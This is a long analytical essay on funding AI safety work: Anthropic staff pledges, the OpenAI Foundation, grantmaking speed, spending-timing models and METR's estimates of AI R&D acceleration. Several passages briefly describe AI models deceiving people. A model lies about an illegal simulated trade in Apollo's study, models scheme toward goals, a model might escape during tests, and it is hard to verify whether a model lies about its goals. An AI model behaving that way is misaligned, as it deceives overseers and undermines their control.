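Anthropic's staff could create several new funders the size of Coefficient Giving. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which KSL values at $112 billion at the listing price. About half of employees are in a programme that matches the shares they donate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion,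 which the company would match with about $53 billion. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, though TechCrunch's interviews suggest safety research and effective altruist charities are likely recipients.

Until November 2026, even a willing donor needed the approval of Anthropic's board to transfer the company's stock. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) describes a notice in which the company warned that it treated unapproved transfers as void. The board did approve some transfers. Employees donated shares in August, and in October Anthropic matched them with about 28 million shares worth $2 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. But a charity can't pay salaries with shares, and one that received stock before the listing also needed the board's approval to sell it.

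Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of the listing and may sell another 35 per cent once Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they will then need a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell. If they make a plan on 1 March 2027, they could sell on 30 April at the earliest, and a funder might need several more months to turn the proceeds into grants.

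The founders have to wait longer. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes the terms in the prospectus shortly before the listing. The founders may transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the date of the prospectus, whichever comes first. They can generally sell the rest after the third-quarter results or 365 days, again whichever comes first. Counting from 18 November 2026, when Anthropic set the price, the latest dates are 17 May 2027 for the first part and 18 November 2027 for the rest.

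The value of the pledges will keep changing in the meantime. The founders' $112 billion was worth about $100 billion at the lowest price in the week after the listing and about $163 billion at the closing price on 3 December. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the pledges are also voluntary and revocable. A funder that promised three years of salaries based on them would be taking a serious risk. Funders can safely use the wait to hire grantmakers and assess projects, so that the money isn't delayed again when it arrives.

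Anthropic has also given 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund inside the company. The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, so it may pay for little technical safety research.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in a company whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the stake at around $130 billion. The foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and $40.5 million, to 208 non-profits, in 2025. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it said it would give $1 billion over the next year, and it was still looking for an executive director, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*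 (2026).

A billion dollars a year is less than 1 per cent of $130 billion. The 5 per cent rule would require a private foundation with that much money to give about $6.5 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation apparently has no compulsory minimum. *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026) put the foundation's assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and reported that by early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so these figures need better confirmation. If they are right, the foundation has expanded its giving very quickly, though much of the approved money had not yet reached recipients.

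Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for safety. One of its three priority programmes is AI resilience, which covers the safety of models but also the protection of young users and preparation for biological threats. Another $50 million went to 163 local non-profits exploring uses of AI in social services, the arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

New funders can also reduce existing funders' capacity by hiring their staff. The OpenAI Foundation hired its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, from Coefficient Giving. Such a hire helps the new foundation start faster but doesn't increase the number of experienced grantmakers.

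### Faster ways to give money away

Small, rapid rounds give up some checking to move faster. In 2026 grantmaking.ai planned a $1 million round with Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, offering grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and deciding within weeks. If the first round went well, the organisers hoped to give about $1 million a month. That could make a big difference to an independent researcher about to run out of money, but $12 million a year is little more than 1 per cent of Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants. Small grants also use a lot of staff time per dollar. If each $25,000 grant took only five hours, giving away $1 million would take 200 hours, the same as for the invented foundation's much larger grants.

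Regranting increases the number of people who can approve grants, because a funder gives trusted outsiders their own budgets and lets them choose the recipients. By June 2022, the FTX Future Fund's regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, while its open call had led to 69 grants and investments worth about $26 million. But the funder gives up control and consistency. Regrantors tend to know the people they fund, which helps them judge quickly but creates conflicts of interest, and nobody compares all the proposals side by side. The Future Fund collapsed before it could learn much from how its grants turned out.

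Shared databases would save funders from each researching the same groups. Grantmaking.ai aims to give every organisation a public profile that shows how long its money will last and includes reviews from experienced assessors. New donors would benefit most, because much of this information now circulates in private conversations. But reviewers may be less frank in public, especially about people they might work with later. If every donor relies on the same few reviews, a single mistake could leave a good project with no funding.

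Formal scoring is meant to make decisions more consistent and easier to challenge. Its main advocate in AI safety used to run grant competitions for homelessness services. Applicants could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments they had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't measure, and everyone could see the results. In 2025 the advocate complained that the five largest AI safety funders applied no formal criteria to most governance grants. He was not a neutral observer, because he had run an AI policy group that depended on such funders, but he makes a good point that unwritten criteria are hard to criticise or improve.

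Scoring works less well when nobody agrees on what counts as success. A funder can't measure how much a policy paper reduced the chance of a catastrophe as easily as it can count apartments. Giving points for citations or meetings with officials might reward groups for producing those instead of reducing risk. The advocate would let grantmakers overrule a score if they explained why in writing. This would keep some flexibility, but a team already short of time would have to write the criteria and the explanations.

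The Institute for Progress looks for project plans separately from the people who will run them. It pays $10,000 for a proposal that it publishes and $1,000 for an idea that leads to one, even if the author doesn't want to run the project. It then helps find a leader and a donor. Grantmakers have less to assess because others have already worked out the plan, and applicants no longer need to be good at both strategy and management. But a founder may care less about somebody else's idea, or may want to change it as soon as the money arrives.

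Careful assessment doesn't guarantee good choices either. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and some people in AI safety now consider that grant a bad mistake. A funder can limit the damage from a quick decision by paying in stages. For the $400,000 proposal, it could pay the researcher $100,000 after a week of basic checks so that she can start work, then decide on the rest after a full assessment. If the assessment goes badly, the funder loses at most a quarter of the grant.

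## How quickly a grant becomes safety work

A researcher who already has a plan and a team can produce something useful within months of receiving a grant. A new organisation often needs one to three years to produce the work it becomes known for. Funders who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have good reason to spend faster than they have so far, but a hundredfold increase in spending would probably buy only a few times as much research.

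Absorptive capacity is the amount of new money a research field can turn into useful work in a given time. A field can always spend more, but that doesn't necessarily produce more useful work. If funders doubled the pay of 1,000 researchers who each earn $250,000, the field would spend another $250 million a year, and the only extra research would come from people whom the higher pay attracted or kept.

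### After the money arrives

A researcher with a $400,000 grant to study hidden reasoning can start within days if she works alone at a university that has the computers she needs. If she wants to found an organisation, she first has to register it, open a bank account and set up a payroll, or find a charity willing to host her.

The grant recipient then has to hire. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, asked candidates for one job to apply by 20 October for a January start (*Research Manager*, 2026). That is 10 to 15 weeks from the deadline to the start date, not counting the time the post was already open. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers most want people who can lead work independently from the start. Such people are rare, and experience in other fields doesn't transfer easily. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13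 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

Hiring beginners is easier, but someone has to supervise them. Training programmes expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, which may be more people than worked in the whole field a year earlier. In interviews in late 2025, hiring managers said a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of work suffers. They also said a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work without close supervision.

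A grant recipient can rent a modest amount of computing power almost at once, but access to models is harder to buy. Anyone can examine the inner workings of a model whose weights are public, but she needs a developer's permission to do the same with its best private models. If permission takes six months, she may have to test her method on a weaker model and hope that the result carries over to the stronger one.

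Policy work has a further delay because officials tend to trust people whose earlier advice proved sound. A new think tank can publish a report in its first month but may need years to become the group a legislator calls before a vote. Some government jobs also require citizenship or a security clearance, which a grant can't provide.

### How long real projects took

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to decide on grants for its Alignment Project in under four months. According to *How to apply*, the project would open on 30 July 2025, first-stage applications would close on 10 September and AISI would decide by 19 November. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the government's announcement of the awards to 20 February 2026. That was three months after the planned decision date, though some applicants may have heard earlier.

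Projects were supposed to begin within two weeks of signing an agreement. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their milestones, so a group without savings could struggle to pay its first salaries. A one-year project that began in March 2026 would finish about 20 months after the programme opened.

AISI grew quickly for a public body. The British government announced £100 million for its predecessor, a taskforce, in April 2023, and the institute published test results for five large language models 13 months later, in May 2024. A funder probably can't expect a large new organisation to move much faster, since few founders have a government's money and its ability to reach AI developers.

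Small groups can be faster. Apollo Research, a non-profit that grew out of MATS, launched in May 2023. By November it had shown a model making an illegal trade in a simulated company and then lying about it. Its better-known study of scheming, in which models deceived people to achieve a goal that was usually in their instructions, came in December 2024, 19 months after the launch. Redwood Research started in 2021 and published a paper on making models more reliable in May 2022. In December 2023 it published its first paper on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. AI control became Redwood's most influential line of work, but a funder who judged the group after one year would not have seen any of it.

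Apollo and Redwood are successes, so these dates are a poor guide to the average new group. A group that closes after a year of failed hiring never produces a result, so it has no date to compare.

### How many people work on AI safety?

A count from September 2025 found about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. The same author estimated 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers had grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010.

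These figures are rough. The author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The count mostly leaves out people who do relevant work at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety groups, and it misses many Chinese researchers. It includes 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, while one of the center's members counted about 18. It is also too high in places. It includes Apart Research twice, and it lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre although a colleague there thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

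The count is also out of date, because Anthropic moved at least 270 people to safety and security in 2026. That equals a quarter of the 2025 total, though many of them work on computer security rather than studying how models behave. Even if the count were wrong by a factor of two, the field would be small enough that having only a few hundred experienced people would limit its growth.

### Will an 18-month project finish in time?

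Suppose a funder pays for a new group to build a test for hidden reasoning. The work takes 18 months from the day the money arrives:

1. The founder sets up the organisation in two months.
2. She takes four months to hire three researchers.
3. The team spends three months learning the problem and arranging access to computers and models.
4. They run experiments for six months.
5. They write up the test and help a developer to adopt it, which takes three months.

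Nobody knows the deadline, so the funder has to treat it as a range of possible dates. Say that the danger is as likely as not to arrive within 24 months. One possibility is that the risk is the same every month, however long people have already waited. The chance that the project finishes in time is then

2^(−18/24) ≈ 59%.

Alternatively, the danger may depend on something with a rough schedule, such as a new generation of models. If the date follows a bell curve centred on month 24, with a standard deviation of six months, the project has an 84 per cent chance of being in time, because it finishes in month 18, one standard deviation before the centre.

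| Months from payment to result | In time if the risk is constant | In time if the date is near month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 71% | 98% |
| 18 | 59% | 84% |
| 24 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 42% | 16% |

A six-month delay lowers the chance of finishing before the danger arrives by 9 percentage points if the risk is constant over time, and by 34 if the danger is expected near month 24. If there is an even chance that hiring takes six months longer than planned, the chance of finishing in time falls to 55 per cent in the first case and 67 per cent in the second. A funder who expects danger to come with a particular generation of models should therefore care a great deal about delays that would push a project past that point.

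A project can finish in time and still fail. If only one such project in five produces a working test, the original plan has a 12 to 17 per cent chance of helping before the danger arrives. Approving the grant takes additional months.

### Spending now or later

The table shows one reason to spend early. The founders of Anthropic may be unable to sell most of their shares until November 2027. If they donated the proceeds that month and each project took 18 months, the results would arrive in May 2029. Donors with cash today could start the same projects about a year earlier.

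Early grants also create organisations that later funders can support. A foundation that receives $10 billion in 2028 will probably look for organisations with good records, so someone has to found those organisations earlier, in 2026 for example. Small donors may therefore do more by starting new groups than by adding to the budgets of established ones, provided they can accept that many of the new groups will fail. Some opportunities also expire. A campaign for a law has to happen before legislators vote, and a student choosing between careers in 2026 may have settled into one by 2028.

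Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that some work, such as building a strong community of safety researchers in China, can't wait even if advanced AI is far away, because it would take a long time. By contrast, detailed plans that rely on existing techniques are most valuable if advanced AI is close.

Waiting has advantages too. Researchers can study the dangers of an actual model better than those of an imagined one, so money spent when the danger is closer may be better targeted. AI may also make research cheaper, and investments can grow. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that the company was worth $380 billion in February 2026, when it was about to let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. The founders' pledges were worth about $38 billion at that valuation and $112 billion at the November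 listing price. An employee who sold in the spring and gave the money away at once gave about a third of what the same shares would have raised in November. But single stocks can collapse, and a donor who had instead held shares in Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange would have lost everything.

### The case for patience

"Patient philanthropy" is the view that donors who care about future people as much as present ones should often invest their money and give most of it later. The economist Philip Trammell has developed the theory most fully. $1 million invested at 5 per cent a year after inflation grows to about $4.3 million in 30 years. If the opportunities are as good then as they are today, a donor who waits can fund about four times as much work.

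How much of the money to spend each year depends on how fast later spending loses its value. In a simple version of the problem, every doubling of annual spending does the same amount of good, and money becomes useless once advanced AI arrives. Let d be the rate at which the funder discounts the future for all other reasons, and h the constant yearly risk that AI arrives. The best rate of spending, as a share of the remaining capital, is

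d + h.

Under these assumptions, the return on investments does not affect the result. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the funder richer later, so an extra dollar does less good then, and the two effects cancel.

If d is 0.5 per cent and there is no prospect of advanced AI, the funder should spend only 0.5 per cent a year. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 18 years, h is about 3.9 per cent and the spending rate rises to 4.4 per cent. If it has the same chance of arriving within two years, as in the example above, the spending rate is about 35 per cent. The same theory can therefore support spending slowly or quickly, and funders who disagree about how fast to spend may simply disagree about when AI will arrive.

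### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk, M. Each year it spends x on research and y on influence over developers and governments, and invests the rest at a return r. With their best guesses for most of the inputs, the stocks of money, research (R) and influence (I) change as follows:

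dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The exponents on x and y mean that doubling the research budget speeds up research by only 23 per cent, and doubling the influence budget makes influence grow 15 per cent faster. Old research slowly becomes irrelevant, and influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years unless the funder renews it. The factor c shrinks over time as more groups compete for developers' attention.

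Research and influence combine into a level of preparedness, S. If AGI arrives at that moment, the probability that it goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation achieves little when the field is far from ready, a lot in the middle, and little again near the top. The constants k and S₀ represent how hard the problem is. The funder picks the spending plan with the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI.

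The table shows the approximate share of capital the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent, which was too slow in every case. If the problem is hard, the best plan depends heavily on the date. A funder with little time left spends quickly because its savings may never be useful, while one with decades left saves until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

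How much the spending rate matters depends on how hard the problem is and when AGI is due. If the problem is of medium difficulty and AGI is due around 2030, the best plan improves the chance of success by 39 per cent, in relative terms, over spending 4 per cent a year forever. If the problem is hard and AGI is due around 2050, the relative improvement is under 2 per cent.

The model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes but sometimes no longer. A reader in the paper's online discussion objected that the heaviest spending comes after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this discredited the model. Spending most after that date could still make sense because a growing fund may have far more to spend in later years, but the result depends heavily on the assumed growth.

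In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate is much lower, never exceeding 5 per cent a year even if AGI is expected soon, though the model's creator says it is not correct. The model counts the good a philanthropist can do with money left after AGI arrives safely, while Cook and Corlouer's model gives leftover money no value. A donor who cares only about AI risk should also give it no value, but one who would otherwise pay for malaria nets has a reason to hold some back.

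### What 2026 changed

The original inputs are out of date. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI risk, based on effective altruist donors' total wealth of about $32 billion. Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that wealth, and his exchange collapsed within three weeks of publication.

The expected money is now many times larger, and much of it will arrive in lumps as Anthropic's shares become saleable. In the model, however, capital grows smoothly from what funders already have. If extra spending does less good the more a funder spends in a year, donors with cash today should spend more before the new money arrives and leave later years to the new donors. Cook and Corlouer tried a version of the model with new donors arriving and doubted that it would change their advice much, but they were not considering a group of donors who might have 25 times the original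 fund.

The model's middle case also looks less central than it did. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. If a funder now thinks 2030 is more likely, the model's recommended spending rate for a problem of medium difficulty rises from 12 to 30 per cent a year.

In the model, the date of AGI doesn't depend on what the funder does. But Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay shows that developers can change their own schedules, and grantees might persuade them to do so again. This would make spending on influence more valuable, though six weeks is a small shift in a forecast that spans decades.

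Other changes favour patience, or at least make a funder's timing less important. Cook and Corlouer think their biggest omission is research that others pay for. Developers expanded their own safety work considerably in 2026. If that work solves most of the problem, outside funders can't improve the result much, however quickly they act. If outside funders are needed to check the developers' work, their money is hardest to replace where a company can't credibly pay for the checks itself.

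### Spending a hundred times more

Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026. A hundred times that would be $100 billion a year, so the founders' pledges, valued at the listing price, could pay for about one year of grants at that level.

With Cook and Corlouer's best guess, spending a hundred times more on research speeds it up by a factor of

100^0.3 ≈ 4.

They thought the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, which gives a factor between 1.6 and 16. Influence would grow about 2.5 times as fast. Four times as much safety research might still be worth $100 billion if the danger is great enough, but a funder should know that the increase is fourfold, not a hundredfold.

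A funder can give existing researchers much more computing power within months, as AISI already does on a small scale. Its 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. Anthropic has to order its own chips 12 to 18 months ahead, so supplying tens of billions of dollars' worth would take longer.

Prizes can attract people who already have the right skills and don't want to change jobs. They suit problems where judges can easily recognise success, such as breaking out of a sandbox, but not vague ones such as finding a better theory of deception. Contracts with established firms are also quick. A security company can move 50 engineers to a new client within a month, but if every funder hires the same few companies, much of the money will go into higher prices.

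The number of supervisors grows far more slowly. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who each train three juniors for two years, after which half the juniors can supervise others. The field then has 250 seniors. At that pace, it would take about five years to grow tenfold and ten years to grow a hundredfold. Giving each senior six juniors would speed this up if half of them still became supervisors. But if the extra load meant that only a quarter did, the field would again have 250 seniors after two years, and 450 juniors rather than 150 would have finished training unable to supervise.

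The Alignment Project gives a rough indication of how many good proposals lack funding. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, from which reviewers invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. Funding all 101 would have increased the number of projects by 68 per cent. To fund many more, AISI would have had to accept proposals its reviewers had rejected at the first stage. Reviewers may have rejected some good ones because the budget was limited, and more money would attract new applicants, but these figures give little evidence that a hundredfold increase in projects is possible.

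Moderately rapid growth seems possible. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025, and one of its grantmakers judged that the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. If the team could repeat that every year, its grants would grow a hundredfold in under four years. But the grantmaker was judging the team's own grants, mostly before the results were in, and the first increase probably used up a backlog of good projects that had been waiting for attention.

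A field can also suffer when its growth stops. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed, people who had left their jobs to start safety organisations had to compete with more applicants for less money. A funder that wants experienced people to move quickly could put two or three years of their salaries in a separate account before they resign. That would tie up money the funder might later want for something better, but the recruits' careers would not depend on a share price.

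## What shorter timelines change

If dangerous AI is only a year or two away, some safety measures are no longer worth relying on, because nobody could finish them in time. There is good evidence that Anthropic's AI development sped up in 2026, but less evidence about the rest of the industry. The choice of which measures to give up also depends on how much of the safety work AI can do and how much developers can slow their own progress.

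### The minimum-time argument

The argument for giving up slow measures has two premises:

1. Some safety measures take a minimum number of months, however much money and effort people put into them.
2. The time available is falling below that minimum.

It concludes that developers and funders should drop the slower measures and work on quicker ones. A safeguard that engineers must design into a data centre might not protect a training run for a year or more. A federal law would probably take effect in 2028, and defending model weights against the most capable states would take years. A developer that expects to lose control of a model in 2027 can't count on any of these being ready in time.

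Models also improve while people work on a measure. If some measure of capability doubles every D months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/D).

METR's "time horizon" is one such measure. It is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon doubled every seven months in METR's original estimate, but about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. The table uses four months as a round figure for the recent pace and adds a hypothetical case in which progress is twice that fast.

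| Doubling time | Growth during a one-year security project | Growth during a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 months | 64 times | 1.6 times |

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, engineers who spend a year building a sandbox for today's models will finish it when models can do tasks eight times as long. They therefore have to design it for those later models from the start. A six-week delay postpones much less growth than that, so it helps most when a repair is nearly finished. However, a model that can do tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous, and some protections, such as disconnecting a computer from the internet, weaken little as models improve.

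### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best evidence that the time available is shrinking comes from Anthropic's records. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff studied the company's internal test results, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of Epoch AI's index, making about two years' progress at the earlier rate in one year.

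Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought AI's help with research explained most of the current speed-up, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

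The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, without data from the newest models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

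METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, as METR concedes, which could explain the lower figure. Some of the acceleration would then come from Anthropic catching up rather than the whole industry speeding up. The index also mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

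Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though developers have given it free access to their models.

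Measuring the pace takes time too. METR published its findings 12 weeks after it started. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, almost four months passed before the public heard about it. At a doubling time of four months, models' time horizons would nearly double in that period.

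### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version, thinks the finding implies a much larger speed-up for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through better algorithms as well as more training compute. Suppose that better algorithms normally supply a share a of progress. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve m times as fast, where

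(1 − a) + am = 2, so m = 1 + 1/a.

m is 2.5 if algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress, and 3 if they account for half. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

Finding better algorithms takes both ideas and experiments, which need computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour × computing power. To multiply output by m with the same computing power, researchers' labour would have to become m² times as productive, which is 4 to 9 times for an m of 2 to 3. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate for today to about 10 times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

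In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is similar to Cotra's figure. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. Cotra's figure is also uncertain, so the match may be a coincidence.

If AI keeps making researchers faster, they will build better AI sooner, which will make them faster again. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this process gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a slower extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. Both forecasts assume no serious bottleneck. METR saw none for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and isn't confident.

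### Slower forecasts

Many researchers have expected much slower progress. In a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast for the same question was 2060. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year is a poor basis for a long-term plan, and these respondents had not seen the models of 2026.

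The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt inventions and change how they work. This is a good argument about jobs and economic growth. It is less reassuring about the risk of a model escaping during a developer's own tests, which doesn't depend on anyone else adopting the model.

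The recent acceleration may also be partly measurement error. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, about twice the figure for the previous leader. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, and he thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR's later study partly addresses this objection by using a different measure and more data, but it doesn't address his other objection, that real work is rarely as tidy as a test. *METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026.

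Most recent surprises have been that progress was faster than expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration. A cautious planner might therefore assume that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but should not assume that it will keep doubling or that every developer has sped up as much.

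### Which safety work can AI speed up?

AI speeds up work that a computer can check. OpenAI used agents to find weaknesses in its research systems before restarting training in October, and engineers can test whether an attack still works. Anthropic uses Claude to write replacements for software it used to buy, which reduces the number of suppliers an attacker could exploit. Engineers can test whether these programs do their job. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei described this work, so some investors evidently believed it could succeed.

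Research on alignment is harder to automate. An AI agent can run hundreds of experiments on a model that researchers have trained to lie, because the researchers know the right answer and can check the agent's results against it. Nobody has a known answer to check against when the question is whether a new model is lying about sharing its developer's goals. Agents could produce many plausible studies of that question, but people would still have to decide which to believe and consider whether the agents had the same fault they were looking for.

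Cotra's arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how much time automation could save. If AI makes a safety researcher's labour ten times as productive, and computing power matters as much as labour, experiments run about 3.2 times as fast (√10). The 18-month project in the previous section, in which a new group builds a test for hidden reasoning, includes six months of experiments. Those would shrink to about two months, but registering the organisation, hiring, learning the problem and getting a developer to adopt the test would take as long as before. The total would fall only to about 14 months.

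Now suppose the danger was 24 months away at the old pace of progress, and the pace doubles, so it is 12 months away. The new group would have finished six months early at the old pace but now finishes two months late, even with help from AI. An existing team that can skip registration and hiring would take about eight months and still finish in time. The minimum-time argument therefore counts against new organisations much more than against research itself.

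AI does little to speed up the delivery of chips or the construction of a data centre. It can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still need time to hear objections and find a majority. AI can help testers run more tests each day, but some unexpected faults appear only after many people have spent time using a model for long and unusual tasks.

### Waiting periods for new models

Developers partly control the pace, so the time available isn't fixed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details of Amodei's proposed waiting period, which is meant to slow recursive self-improvement (RSI) directly. Developers already use AI to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, and Amodei considers much of this unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build another, without people taking part or understanding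 the result. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

A waiting period separates these extremes without an exact definition of either. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer would not be allowed to use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's 14-day trial exempts safety and security research.

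How much a wait slows research depends on how quickly AI helpers are improving. If a helper's contribution to the speed of research doubles every T months, then a wait of L months leaves researchers with an older helper and slows them by

1 − 2^(−L/T).

If T is six months, a 14-day wait slows research by about 5 per cent and a 75-day wait by about 25 per cent. Over nine months, the shorter wait sets progress back by roughly two weeks and the longer one by a little over two months.

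Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about advanced AI, and has estimated the effects with a far more detailed model.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. If a law covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, a developer might train its models in smaller steps to avoid the wait.

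Lifland's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls the same delay substantial, but he is comparing it with the few months that separate rival companies. A six-week delay can therefore weaken Anthropic's competitive position without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

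Anthropic recently finished training the three unreleased models very roughly six weeks apart. At that pace, a 14-day wait would leave researchers without the newest model about a third of the time, while a 75-day wait would usually leave them two models behind. The longer wait would also give people time to examine each model before it helped build others.

The 14-day rule is also easy to weaken. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities and which counts as safety. The distinction is often unclear, since a better training method can make a model both more obedient and more capable. An embedded evaluator could check records of who used the model and for what. Without such a check, the rule depends on researchers choosing not to use the best tool available, even when a deadline is close.

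### How much time does safety need?

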